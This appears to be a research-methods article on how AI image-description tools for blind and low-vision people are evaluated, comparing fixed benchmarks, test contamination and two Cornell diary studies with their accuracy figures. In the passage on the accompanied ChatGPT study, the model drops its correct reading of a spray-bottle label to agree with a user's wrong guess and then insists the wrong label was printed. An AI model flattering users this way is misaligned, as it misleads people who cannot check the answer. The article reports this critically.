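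With a fixed test set, every model gets the same pictures, so researchers can change one thing and measure its effect. When Xiao and colleagues replaced their instructions for helping a blind user with ordinary ones, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.1%. In a field study, people take different photos each day, so researchers could not separate a change this small from the differences between photos.

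A fixed set can also be large. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the measured accuracy will usually be within this margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For GPT-4o on EgoBlind's 2,565 test questions, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. With 300 questions, it would be 5.6 points. The real margins are somewhat wider because there are several questions about each video.

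Test set size matters even more when comparing results by type of flaw. Garg and colleagues had 143 photos whose only flaw was blur. The 316 photos from the 2024 diary study at Cornell Tech included only about 25 that were not clear, too few to compare models on blurred photos.

### No second photo

In daily life, someone who gets a useless answer can take another photo or ask again. A fixed test scores only the first attempt, so it underestimates how often people eventually get what they need.

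The VisAssist results suggest that this effect is sometimes small. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.36 on clips that showed the answer and 3.30 on all clips. If perfect advice had led the volunteers to film the answer every time, the model's average score would probably have risen by only about 0.06. The effect could be much larger for VizWiz, where far more of the questions were unanswerable.

It also depends on whether the tool gives useful advice. In one VIABench video, a user wants to know how much time is left on a washing machine, but the display is too small to read. GPT-5 responded with instructions to move the camera closer and tilt it to reduce glare. Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly answered that 25 minutes remained. Two open models replied that the control panel showed the time, which doesn't help a blind person.

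GPT-5's advice looks sensible, but a recorded video cannot show whether it would have worked. VisAssist includes conversations in which volunteers filmed again after getting feedback, but Gao and colleagues did not test models on them. Søgaard told Hildebrandt that studies closer to real use are needed to find out whether a system helps people retake a photo before an error leads to a bad decision.

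### Purposes that researchers guessed afterwards

Most EgoBlind questions are guesses about what the person filming wanted to know. Even when someone did ask a question, the reason for it may be unclear. Liu and colleagues give the example of a blind person asking whether there is tactile paving nearby. "Yes" would be a correct answer, but the person probably wants to know where the paving is.

Scores based on the literal question therefore probably overstate how much an answer helps. To measure the difference, Li and colleagues used AI models to rewrite EgoBlind's reference answers to include directions, distances and safe next steps where needed, and four reviewers checked the results against the videos. An AI judge then marked correctness and usefulness separately. In one example, "Pull the door handle" was correct but got only 3 out of 5 for usefulness, because it left out where the handle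 was.

The best of the trained models got 67.0% of the answers right and averaged 3.29 out of 5 for usefulness. The usefulness scores are weak evidence because they came from an AI judge, not from blind or low-vision people. The accuracy figures also favour models trained on the rewritten answers, because the test answers were rewritten in the same way.

Some questions are also easy to guess. When Li and colleagues gave three of their trained models the questions without any video, the models still got 27% to 31% right, probably because training had taught them which answers were common. In EgoBlind, "yes", "no" and "I do not know" make up a third of the reference answers. A correct guess raises the score, but someone who needs to know whether there is an obstacle ahead cannot rely on it.

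Guessing the user's purpose can also make a score too low. If the references describe a bus stop as "directly in front", a judge may reject an answer that names the shop next to the stop, although a user who knows the street might find that answer more helpful.

### Photos and habits that age

Companies redesign packaging, phones improve, and people learn to ask for different things. These changes could raise or lower a model's score, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Measuring it would require new photos of similar things, scored by the same rules as the old ones.

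Scores on older photos are probably too low for today's users because phone cameras have improved. Blur was far rarer in the 2024 diary photos than in VizWiz. By the earlier estimate, removing blur would raise GPT-4.1's accuracy on flawed product photos by about nine percentage points. Someone with a new phone would gain less if some of their photos were still blurred.

Changes in how people use these tools could make scores on an old test set too high. Users can now ask follow-up questions, and some ask about medicines or small print that they might not have sent to a stranger through VizWiz. Old packaging could raise or lower the score, because a model's training data may include thousands of pictures of a discontinued label or none.

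### Photos that models have already seen

If a model's training data include the test photos and their answers, its score will be too high. Results from Karamolegkou and colleagues show that training a model on a test's own data can raise its score. PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V 2.6, both trained on VizWiz question data, scored highest on the VizWiz questions, with 75.6% and 72.2%. The best of the other models scored 65.1%.

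This does not prove that they had memorised the answers, because a model can learn from VizWiz's separate training portion how short the answers should be and when to reply "unanswerable". But the advantage did not carry over to other languages. On the translated questions PaliGemma fell to 16.9% and MiniCPM-V 2.6 to 30.7%, often because they answered in English. Qwen2-VL, which scored 61.9% in English, got 44.9%.

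Exact copies of test images in the training data are usually a smaller problem. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compared CLIP's training data with 35 test sets. Nine had no detectable overlap, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the highest was 21.5%. If 2.2% of a test's images are copies, they can add at most 2.2 percentage points to accuracy. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that at least 6.6% of the questions in MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, used images from common training sets.

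Developers sometimes train on a benchmark deliberately. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) reports that the training data for Qwen-VL-Chat included the MS COCO captions. Other developers try to remove any overlap. For *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), they compared their training data with 62 tests and deleted the 0.19% that matched.

It is harder to tell whether a model has already seen a test without access to its training data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) looked for signs of exposure in 12 combinations of model and test. Only two results were statistically significant, and the researchers attributed a suspicious signal on the PathVQA test to the order of its questions.

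Using newly recorded videos lowers the risk that a model has already trained on the test footage, but only until researchers publish them. The VisAssist clips are now public, so later models could train on them. Most of the videos in EgoBlind and VIABench came from public websites, so models could have trained on the footage before the tests existed, though not on the questions and answers that the researchers added.

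### Nobody acts on the answer

VIABench's guided tasks come closest to following someone through an activity, but the model's replies can't change what happens in the recorded video. At each turn, the researchers also gave the model the correct instructions from earlier turns instead of its own. If a model directed the user to the wrong side of the room, it would start the next turn as if it had given the correct direction.

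This probably makes the score too high for longer tasks, where mistakes add up. Suppose a model gives the right instruction 80% of the time and a task takes four instructions. If any mistake ruins the task, the user succeeds 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. Real users would do better than this if they noticed a mistake, for example by feeling no handle where the model said there was one. VIABench cannot show how often they would notice, and sighted people acted out the guided tasks.

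A test also cannot measure the harm a mistake would cause. In another VIABench video, a user standing on a fixed staircase asks why the escalator isn't moving. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro explained that these were stairs and that there were escalators on either side. Two open models suggested that the escalator was out of order. A user who believed them might give up on the escalators or ask station staff about a nonexistent fault. Liu and colleagues told their AI judge to look for errors that affect safety, but a dangerous answer can only score zero, the same as a harmless wrong one.

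## How a diary study of image descriptions is run

In a diary study, people use a tool in their daily lives for days or weeks and record each use. The photos and questions come from their own needs, and researchers can ask afterwards what they did with the answer, which is impossible with a fixed test set. However, diary studies have few participants and give researchers much less control.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *NavSight in the Wild* that people behave differently in a laboratory, and that a laboratory does not reproduce bad phone signals, strangers' reactions or needs that change over time. They gave 12 people with low vision a phone app that highlights kerbs, vehicles and other objects on the live camera view, and had them use it outdoors for a week. Sun glare and reflections on wet ground made the highlights hard to see, and passers-by could think the participants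 were filming. Earlier tests of similar systems took place indoors on set tasks, so they could not have revealed these problems.

Two diary studies of image descriptions from Cornell each lasted two weeks and followed nearly the same steps. Gonzalez and colleagues used an older captioning model and published their study in 2024. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used a VLM, ran their study from October to December 2024, and published it in 2026.

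### Finding participants

| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 (12 blind, 4 with low vision) | 20 (13 blind, 7 with low vision) |
| Ages | 24 to 67 | 19 to 75 |
| Found through | Mailing lists of the National Federation of the Blind | LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, San Francisco |
| Requirements | Adult with an iPhone and a visual impairment that can't be corrected | Blind or low-vision adult with an iPhone who had used Seeing AI or Be My AI |
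| Payment | $60 | $100 |
| Model | Microsoft's captioning model | GPT-4o |

Organisations for blind people can reach many volunteers quickly, but people who have no contact with them are less likely to hear about the study. Neither study included Android users. All the participants in the 2024 study and 18 of the 20 in the 2026 study lived in the United States.

### The first session

Each participant began with a video call of an hour or more. In the 2024 study, the researchers asked about the person's sight and experience with AI tools, helped them install the app and had them submit a test entry. In the 2026 study, the call ended only after the participant had submitted an entry without help. This practice matters because the diary of someone who struggles with the app and gives up will look much like that of someone who had nothing to photograph.

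The 2026 team told participants to use the app as much as they were comfortable with, but not to base critical decisions on its answers alone. The 2024 team asked for at least one photo a day and let participants keep using other tools, because the study app could not read text. Photos of letters or medicine labels would therefore often have gone to another app and been missing from the diary.

### An app that copies Seeing AI

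Each team built its own app. Gonzalez and colleagues wanted participants to answer the survey right after hearing each description. A further reason for the 2026 team was that Seeing AI and Be My AI give outside researchers no way to collect usage data. Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, a preliminary report on the 2026 study, add that when participants in earlier research had to report each use themselves, for example by email, some dropped out and the data were poorer.

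The 2024 app used the same Microsoft image description service as Seeing AI. A participant took a photo or chose one from the phone, heard the description and pressed "next" to reach the survey. The 2026 app, VisionPal, opened straight to the camera. After the description, the participant could chat with GPT-4o or go to the survey. With each new message, the app sent the model the photo and the whole conversation so far.

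VisionPal sent the same prompt with every first photo. It began "Can you describe what is in this image?" and continued "Limit your response to one sentence". It also included instructions to leave out "any information that might be obvious to a blind person" and to provide information "very likely useful to a blind or low vision person". The researchers gave the model no other instructions.

They asked for one-sentence descriptions because they wanted participants to ask questions, and a pilot with two BLV people suggested that one sentence was enough to start from. Be My AI gives much longer descriptions, so its users may need fewer follow-up questions. VisionPal's participants started a conversation in 68% of entries, and some of these were probably about details a longer description would have included. One participant, who started only six conversations in 26 entries, said other apps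 gave her more information with less prompting.

GPT-4o received only the photo and the prompt, so it had to guess what the person already knew from touch or sound. Someone holding a can knows that it is a can, but someone photographing a shelf may not know that there are cans on it.

Diary studies also take a long time to publish. VisionPal used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was 20 months old when the paper came out in April 2026. Gonzalez and colleagues worked on their study for two years and collected their diaries before Be My AI existed.

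### The survey and the daily reminder

In 2024 each participant answered five questions after each photo: where they were, what information they wanted, how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the description, and whether they had other comments. The 2026 survey added a question about problems during the interaction.

The question about what information participants wanted is especially useful, because builders of fixed test sets often have to guess the purpose of a photo. One VisionPal user asked whether there was a patch of dirt beside the pavement. He wanted to know if someone had collected the old furniture he had left out for donation, which isn't clear from his question alone. Participants answer this survey question after hearing the description, so the description may influence what they say they wanted.

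Gonzalez and colleagues used a five-point scale for satisfaction, with a neutral middle, and a four-point scale for trust. They treated trust as a willingness to act on a description and left out the neutral option. The 2026 team used five points for both. To compare trust across the studies, they converted their average trust rating to the older scale, and their figures fit a conversion in which 1 stays 1 and 5 becomes 4. The labels don't match after this conversion, because "somewhat trustworthy" goes from 3 on the newer scale to 2.5, while "somewhat" was 3 on the older one.

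The 2024 app sent no reminders, and participants submitted between 13 and 39 entries each. Gonzalez and colleagues recommended notifications for future studies, so VisionPal sent one every day. Participation was still uneven, from 5 to 62 entries per person, perhaps because the 2026 team recommended daily use but did not require it. Four of the 20 participants submitted fewer than 14 entries, or less than one a day.

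### The closing interview

Both studies ended with an interview of roughly 60 to 90 minutes. Before each interview in 2026, a researcher read the participant's diary and marked entries to ask about. The participant could reopen old entries in VisionPal during the call, which made it easier to remember a photo from ten days earlier.

The 2024 team asked questions such as "What did you do with the information the app provided?" They also asked for overall ratings of trust and satisfaction on a seven-point scale, separate from the diary ratings. A person who remembers one especially bad failure might rate the app lower overall than they did in the diary.

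### Which entries count

The 2024 participants submitted 354 entries. Gonzalez and colleagues dropped 22 because a technical fault had prevented a description and 16 because they were the test entries from the first session, leaving 316.

The 2026 team kept all 551 entries made between the two interviews, including 105 without a completed survey. (Their table of entries per person instead lists 441 complete and 110 incomplete.) Most incomplete entries still had the photo, the description and any conversation, so the researchers could check the model's accuracy.

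The 2024 and 2026 studies counted technical faults differently. In 2026 the system failed to respond to 18 of the 549 answerable questions, and the researchers kept these in the total. Dropping them, as the 2024 team did, would have raised the share of correct answers from 56.6% to 58.6%.

The missing surveys matter more for the ratings. According to the preliminary report, some participants closed the app right after the description and others lost the connection. Someone who closes the app may have heard all they needed or may have given up. Average satisfaction was 4.13 out of 5 across the 446 completed surveys. It would fall to about 3.5 if all the missing ratings were 1, and rise to 4.3 if they were all 5. The missing surveys were also concentrated among a few people, one of whom left 33 of 62 entries incomplete.

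### Coding the entries

Researchers turn the diaries into numbers by coding them, which means giving each entry labels from a fixed list. Suppose someone photographs a frozen lasagne in her kitchen. The app describes "a box of vegetable lasagne", she asks how long to cook it, and the app answers "40 minutes". The box gives 45 minutes. The 2026 team would have coded such an entry in five ways:

| Code | What the researchers go by | Label for the lasagne |
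|---|---|---|
| Goal | What she wrote in the survey | Reading text |
| Place | What she wrote in the survey | Living space |
| Accuracy of the description | The photo and the description | 3 out of 3, no hallucinations |
| Answerability | The photo and her question | Answerable, if the cooking time is legible |
| Correctness | The photo, her question and the answer | Incorrect |

If her thumb had covered the cooking time, the question would have been unanswerable. The made-up "40 minutes" would not have counted as an error, because the researchers scored correctness only for answerable questions. This excluded 77 of the 626 questions, so the published error rate doesn't show how often the model invented an answer when the photo did not contain one.

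Goals can be hard to code. Gonzalez and colleagues distinguished between identifying an object and identifying a feature of a known object, so a photo of a shirt could fit either goal, depending on whether the person already knew it was a shirt. They sorted goals into 11 categories and allowed several per entry. For their statistical tests, they assigned each entry one main goal from five broader groups.

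The 2026 team started from the 2024 list and added categories for goals and places that did not fit. They coded the goal as unknown in the 141 entries where the survey was blank. They sometimes worked out a missing location from entries sent shortly before or after. They sorted the questions by type, first with a list from earlier research. Too many questions fell into one broad group, so in a second round they separated questions about text, visual features and locations.

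### Settling disagreements

In 2024 two researchers separately coded the goals and context of 30 entries, discussed the differences and wrote their definitions in a codebook. They then divided the remaining entries between them. The 2026 team followed the same steps it used for its accuracy scores, and two researchers checked the final reviewer's changes.

Neither paper gives an agreement statistic. The 2024 team could have calculated one from the 30 entries that two people coded separately. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues could have done the same for the preliminary report, in which two researchers separately coded 20 conversations. For the final paper, the researchers coded the first diaries together, so they had no independent labels to compare. Having one person review everything makes the codes more consistent, but any bias that person has, such as reading blurred labels generously,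 affects the whole dataset.

### Correcting for heavy users

Some people take many more photos than others, so a simple percentage of all entries mostly reflects the heavy users. To correct for this, both studies calculated a percentage for each person and then averaged these percentages when they reported goals. The 2026 study did the same for places.

| | Entries | Entries about reading text | Percentage |
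|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Ben | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Both together | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| Average of the two people | | | 47.5% |

An engineer planning server capacity needs the 64% figure, which describes the photos the app received, but a charity deciding which tool to recommend may care more about the 47.5%, which describes the average user.

The 2024 paper prints a formula that adds up the participants' percentages but omits the division by 16 needed to make sense of the published figures. The most common goal, identifying a specific object, appeared in 128 of the 316 entries, or 41%, but its corrected share is 27%. Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers counted entries with several goals. The corrected shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that the researchers divided by the number of goals instead of the number of entries.

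Averaging by person also gives more weight to each entry in a short diary, so a few odd photos there can noticeably change the result. In the 2026 study, a single entry from the person with only five counts as much as about 12 entries from the person with 62.

The 2026 team did not apply this correction to accuracy. Six of the 20 participants asked half of the 626 questions, so the published accuracy depends heavily on what those six wanted to know. In the preliminary report, six people asked 80 questions, with one person asking 33 of them, and 58 of the answers (72.5%) were correct. Averaging the six people's own percentages, which range from 62.5% to 100%, gives 75% instead.

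### Why 549 answers tell less than they seem to

GPT-4o gave answers containing false information to 122 of the 549 answerable questions, or 22.2%. The margin-of-error formula used earlier for EgoBlind gives:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.222 × 0.778 / 549) = about 3.5 percentage points

This formula assumes that the 549 answers are independent, but answers to the same person tend to be similar. One participant used VisionPal in his art studio and repeatedly asked about his clay sculptures. Someone else may have a dark kitchen, an old phone or a hand tremor that affects most of their photos. After 30 answers from one person, the 31st adds less information than an answer from someone new.

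The within-person correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two answers to the same person are no more alike than answers to different people, and 1 if all of a person's answers are equally right or wrong. The margin grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation)

Here *m* is the average number of questions per person, 549 / 20, or about 27. The 2026 paper does not give a within-person correlation, so any value is an assumption. If it is 0.05, the factor is about 1.52 and the margin is 5.3 points instead of 3.5. The 549 answers are then equivalent to about 236 independent ones. The margin would be slightly larger, about 5.7 points, because some people asked many more questions than others. With a correlation of 0.10 and an equal number of questions per person, it would be 6.6 points.

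By the same formula, recruiting more people reduces the margin of error more than running the diary for longer. If the correlation is 0.05, running the diary for four weeks instead of two would reduce the 5.3-point margin to about 4.7. Recruiting 40 people for two weeks would produce the same number of answers but reduce the margin to about 3.7.

These margins account only for chance, not for coding mistakes or differences between the participants and other BLV people.

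### Separating the person from the photo

Gonzalez and colleagues wanted to know whether people were more satisfied in some situations than in others. A simple comparison could mislead, because a person who always gives high ratings might happen to take most of the photos at work. They used linear mixed-effects models, which estimate such habits separately. In simple form:

rating = baseline + effect of the goal + *b* × accuracy + personal tendency + remaining variation

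Accuracy is the researchers' score for the description, from 1 to 3, and *b* is the change in rating for each extra point of accuracy. The personal tendency is how far a person's ratings usually are above or below average. Suppose two people with the same goal hear equally accurate descriptions, and one rates them 3 and the other 5. If the second person usually rates about two points higher, the two people's personal tendencies, not the descriptions, account for the gap in the model.

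The team used goal to model satisfaction and trust separately, then fitted both models again with place instead of goal. They fitted the models with restricted maximum likelihood, which avoids underestimating how much people differ when there are only a few of them. They used the Satterthwaite method to estimate how much independent information supports each comparison.

With eight kinds of place, there are 28 pairs to compare. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of these would look significant by chance even if place made no difference. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore applied the Tukey correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. In their model, satisfaction was about 1.4 points higher in shops than in homes on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant. Few photos came from shops, so the estimate for shops was very uncertain.

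These models treat the step from "very dissatisfied" to "somewhat dissatisfied" as equal to the step from "neutral" to "somewhat satisfied", but participants may not see them as equal. The preliminary report announced statistical tests of whether the VLM did better for some uses than others, but the final 2026 paper presents percentages and averages without such tests.

### Ways the diary can differ from ordinary life

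People may photograph different things when they know that researchers will see the pictures. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that participants still used the app in sensitive situations. They found sensitive content, such as medical papers, financial details or faces, in 91 of the 551 entries. Participants therefore did not hide everything, but the entries can't show which photos they decided not to take.

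All participants in both studies had used AI description tools before. The 2026 team notes that this leaves out beginners, who may not know what these tools can do or may struggle to use them. Beginners would probably take worse photos and get less accurate descriptions. But experienced users may try harder tasks, such as setting up a printer or judging whether food is cooked, so the published accuracy isn't necessarily too high.

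The season also affects what people photograph. The 2026 diaries extended into the American holidays, when some participants were travelling, and the researchers warn that some uses may be less common at other times. Gonzalez and colleagues had a similar problem with participants who were on holiday at foreign resorts, and with others who worked from home and photographed little besides their homes. Spreading the diary periods over a year would help, though the model behind the app might then change during the study.

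The instruction not to base critical decisions on the AI is a necessary safety measure, but it probably made participants more careful. They may have asked about medicines less often or checked more of the answers, though some still asked about doses. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't discuss this possible effect on their results. Because of the instruction, the study is poor evidence of how often people are harmed by acting on a wrong answer.

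Participants also took some photos only to test the app, such as photos of a kitchen sink whose contents they knew. These made up 38 of the 316 entries in 2024, not counting the 16 from the first session. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that some people may have felt obliged to submit something without a real need, but they also argue that BLV people test any new tool to learn what it can do. They propose running longer studies or using apps that participants already know. Daily reminders could make the problem worse, since a notification may prompt someone to photograph the nearest object.

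Participants gave significantly higher ratings when they were testing or learning about the app, so a study with many test photos could make a tool seem more satisfying than it is in ordinary use.

### Other ways to study real use

| Method | Who chooses the task | What the researchers get | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary study | The participant | Photo, AI output and survey | What happened next, unless the participant reports it |
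| Interview | The participant, from memory | The participant's account | The photo and the AI output |
| Accompanied session | Mostly the researchers | A recording of the whole interaction | Everyday needs and familiar places |
| Company logs | The user | Large numbers of real requests | The user's purpose and opinion |

Interviews are cheaper than diaries and can cover months of use. Xie and colleagues learned from interviews how Be My AI users check descriptions against what they can hear or remember. But people can only report the mistakes they noticed. If an app misreads a house number and the user never finds out, the error won't come up in an interview, but a researcher in a diary study may spot it by looking at the photo.

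For *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), Chang, Natalie and colleagues accompanied eight blind or low-vision people while they used ChatGPT's live video mode, which OpenAI released in December 2024. A diary study was impractical because the feature needed an expensive subscription and had daily limits. Two researchers went with each person through nine scenarios in two hours. Four scenarios involved objects, such as finding the chocolate bar with the most cocoa. The other five involved places, such as finding an umbrella in a room or describing the surroundings to a taxi driver. The researchers logged the conversations, recorded video and intervened when someone's safety was at risk.

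Video showed the researchers things that a photo in a diary would miss. ChatGPT told one participant that there was a staircase behind her, and the video showed that there wasn't. A researcher with only her photo could not have checked this. Another participant asked ChatGPT eighteen times whether it could see an umbrella before she found it. A diary coded question by question might record this as eighteen requests, most of them answered, rather than one slow search.

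The researchers also knew the right answers in advance because they had set up the objects. One participant held two identical spray bottles, which ChatGPT correctly identified as ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether they weren't peppermint citrus, it agreed with her and then insisted that "peppermint citrus" was printed on the label.

Because the researchers chose the tasks, their study can't show how often such errors occur in daily life. They did not expect participants to complete every task, so the study doesn't give a success rate either. Participants could also ask the two researchers beside them for help they would not normally have. Chang and colleagues recommend diary or field studies as the next step.

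Diary studies can easily miss needs that people don't bring to any tool, because a diary entry exists only if the person thought the app might help. Starke, Golubova and colleagues (2020), in *Everyday visual demands of people with low vision*, instead gave 32 people a camera mounted on spectacles and asked them to narrate the everyday situations in which they would use a "perfect" sight aid.

Company logs contain far more requests than any of these studies. In *Large-scale assessment of needs in low vision individuals*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues analysed 10,022 calls to Aira, the service with trained human interpreters. Two of the seven researchers worked for Aira. Outsiders rarely get such access, since the companies' systems are closed and the photos are often private. Sharing the photos safely would require users' consent and careful removal of personal details, as it did for VizWiz.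 Companies are probably also reluctant to publish their products' mistakes.

Researchers can get around this by releasing their own app. *ImageExplorer Deployment* (2024) reports a year of data from an app for exploring images by text and touch, released on Apple's App Store. Its 371 users uploaded 651 images, fewer than two each on average, while the 20 people in the 2026 diary study averaged nearly 28 entries. An app store release can reach many more people than a diary study, but with so few images from each person it is hard to tell how someone's use develops or why they stopped.

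## What the diary studies measured

Three diary studies have reported how well AI descriptions served blind and low-vision people in daily life, and each measured something different. A pilot recorded how often users were satisfied. A 2024 study compared descriptions with what a sighted person would see in the photo. A 2026 study counted hallucinations and graded the answers to follow-up questions. Shiri Azenkot of Cornell worked on all three, so the results don't come from independent teams.

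### The pilot and the 2024 study

Elizabeth Kupferstein and colleagues published the pilot in 2020. Four people kept diaries of their use of Seeing AI. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the participants were satisfied with 43.0% of its descriptions. The participants used the app for information they wanted to keep private and to learn about things they could not touch, such as an object behind a glass wall.

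The 43.0% measures satisfaction, not accuracy. A user may be satisfied with a wrong description that she can't check, or dissatisfied with a true one that leaves out what she wanted to know. The sample is also very small. If each person supplied a quarter of the descriptions, and one had liked 80% of hers instead of 20%, the overall rate would have been 15 points higher.

Gonzalez and colleagues scored every description in their own study against its photo. Of the Microsoft captioning model's 316 descriptions, 114 (36%) did not match what a sighted person would see, 101 (32%) partly matched and 101 (32%) mostly matched. The three scores were almost equally common, so the average of 1.96 out of 3 does not mean that a typical description was about half right. A user was slightly more likely to hear a description that did not match the photo than one that mostly matched.

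The researchers also assigned each entry one main goal:

| Main goal | Entries | No match | Partial match | Mostly matched | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a feature of a known object | 115 | 33 | 42 | 40 | 2.06 |
| Learn about or test the app | 76 | 27 | 23 | 26 | 1.99 |
| Identify an object | 76 | 29 | 27 | 20 | 1.88 |
| No specific goal | 30 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 1.80 |
| Describe a scene | 19 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1.79 |

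Scenes had the lowest average accuracy, although the app imitated the Seeing AI channel made for describing them. But that average comes from only 19 entries, and its margin of error, about ±0.37 points, is wide enough to include every other average in the table. Gonzalez and colleagues did not test whether accuracy differed between goals, so the table supports only the broader conclusion that the model did poorly for every goal.

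A description could lose points for omissions. One participant photographed his kitchen sink to test the app and was disappointed that the description mentioned neither the dishes nor the silverware standing in a measuring cup.

### First descriptions from GPT-4o

In the 2026 study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues scored the first description in each entry by counting its hallucinations. Of GPT-4o's descriptions, 505 (91.8%) had none, 41 (7.5%) had one and 4 (0.7%) had two or more. These counts add up to 550, one fewer than the number of entries. The average score was 2.91 out of 3. In one of the four worst cases, a participant photographed a charger for watch batteries, and the model described a dial for adjusting volume or light levels.

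Averaged by person, 66% of diary entries came from homes and other living spaces, and the rest mostly from workplaces, transport, and places such as parks and restaurants. Participants' most common stated goals were identifying something (21%) and reading text, numbers or graphics (14%). One man who was moving house photographed his boxes to find out what was in them, and a Paralympic athlete used the app to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill.

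The limit of one sentence per description helps explain the high score. Suppose each sentence makes four separate statements about a photo, all equally likely to be false. If 91.8% of sentences are free of hallucinations, about 2% of the statements are false. A longer description with 20 such statements would be free of hallucinations only 65% of the time (0.918⁵). The real figure could be lower still, because a model limited to one sentence can stick to what is easiest to see. The 91.8% therefore can't be applied to Be My AI, which gives much longer descriptions.

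### Why the two averages cannot be subtracted

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues compare their average with the one from 2024 and conclude that accuracy rose considerably. Their average is 0.95 points higher, but only the 2024 scale penalised omissions. A description of the kitchen sink that left out all the dishes could get a 3 under the 2026 rule, but a 2024 coder would probably have given it a 2 at most.

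The model, instructions and participants also changed, and the photos probably did too. Better phone cameras would have made the 2026 photos easier to describe, but people also had more reason to photograph labels and letters, because VisionPal, the 2026 app, could read text.

A rough comparison is still possible. Nearly all of the 114 descriptions from 2024 that did not match the photo at all must have contained something false, since a vague but true description would normally count as a partial match. About 36% or more of the 2024 descriptions therefore contained a false statement, compared with 8% in 2026. The improvement is too large to come from the scoring alone, but it is unclear how much is due to the model and how much to the photos.

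Gonzalez and colleagues suggested testing newer models, such as GPT-4, on the data from their 2024 diaries. If coders scored the old and new descriptions of the same photos by one rubric, without knowing which was which, the difference in scores would show the effect of changing the model.

### Answers to follow-up questions

The picture is much less favourable for the 549 answerable questions that participants asked after hearing a description:

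| Outcome | Questions | Share of all 549 | Share of the 468 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% | 66.5% |
| Partly correct (true but incomplete) | 35 | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Partly incorrect (true and false mixed) | 43 | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Incorrect | 79 | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| Abstained | 59 | 10.7% | |
| Technical fault | 18 | 3.3% | |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% | |

In the study's main results, 56.6% of the 549 questions received correct answers and 22.2% received answers containing false information. The total includes 81 questions that received no answer, so these percentages describe what someone can expect before asking. The paper's discussion section also gives a count of 331 correct answers, but only 311 fits the 56.6%.

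To judge an answer they have already heard, users need the accuracy among answered questions only, which leaves out abstentions and technical faults. VisionPal answered 468 questions, 85.2% of the total. Of those answers, 66.5% were correct and 26.1% contained false information. This means it answered 56.6% of all questions correctly.

If incomplete but true answers are included, 73.9% of the answers given were successes. Including them may be fair when someone asks for the colours of a shirt and hears two of the three, but it is less fair for a list of ingredients, where a missing ingredient might be an allergen.

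The preliminary report on the same study had better results. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues marked 72.5% of the answers correct, 18.75% incorrect and 6.25% partial. With 80 questions from only six people, the margin of error is at least ten points, so chance could account for much of the gap between 72.5% and 56.6%.

Part of the gap probably comes from the coding. In the preliminary report, 2.5% of questions went unanswered, compared with 14.8% in the full study. For the preliminary figures, the coders considered whether the system had abstained when it needed to, so they may have counted justified refusals as correct answers. In the full study, they labeled abstentions separately and left out the unanswerable questions.

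### Reading text was the weakest skill

Participants asked about text or graphics more than anything else, in 156 of the 549 questions. VisionPal did far worse on these than on the rest:

| | Text and graphics | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 156 | 393 |
| Correct or partly correct | 64 (41%) | 282 (72%) |
| Contained false information | 54 (35%) | 68 (17%) |
| Abstained | 28 (18%) | 31 (8%) |
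| No usable reply | 10 (6%) | 12 (3%) |
| False information as a share of answers given | 46% | 19% |

Nearly half of the answers VisionPal gave to questions about text contained something false. The gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance, even after accounting for similarity among questions from the same person.

The overall error rate therefore depends on what people ask. Text was the subject of 28% of the questions in this study and 44% of the answers with false information. At the same error rates, someone who asked about text half the time would get false information in 26% of replies instead of 22%, and someone who used the app only to read their post would get it in 35%.

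Among the other question types, VisionPal correctly answered 57.9% of the 121 identification questions, such as which character a figurine represents, and 77.1% of the 86 questions about visual features such as colour. It also correctly answered 68.3% of the 104 verification questions, such as whether there is orange juice in the photo. Many of these need only a yes or no, so a model can often be right by luck, which makes the 68.3% less impressive.

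Twenty-one questions asked where something was. The published share with false information is 31.8%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 52%. The remaining 61 questions asked for a general description.

Whether a tool with these error rates is worth using depends on how much harm a mistake does. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points. VisionPal's 311 correct answers outweigh its 122 answers with false information only if *k* is below about 2.5. For questions about text, the limit is about 1.2, even if partly correct answers earn a full point. A wrong colour might do little more harm than a right one does good, but a wrong cooking temperature could easily do more harm than that, unless the user notices the mistake.

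### Why the answers were worse than the descriptions

Questions about text only partly explain why answers contained false information more often than first descriptions did. When those questions are excluded, 19% of answers still contained false information, compared with 8% of first descriptions.

The questions were a harder sample than the photos. The model's opening sentence could mention anything in the photo, whereas a question was about one detail, often a small one. Participants also asked questions mostly when the description had not given them what they needed. If the first sentence correctly identified a jar and the person wanted nothing more, the entry counted as a success for the descriptions but did not count toward the answers.

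Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that models become less reliable as conversations get longer, as earlier research found. This can't explain much, because participants asked an average of only 1.7 questions per conversation. The study also does not break down accuracy by position in the conversation.

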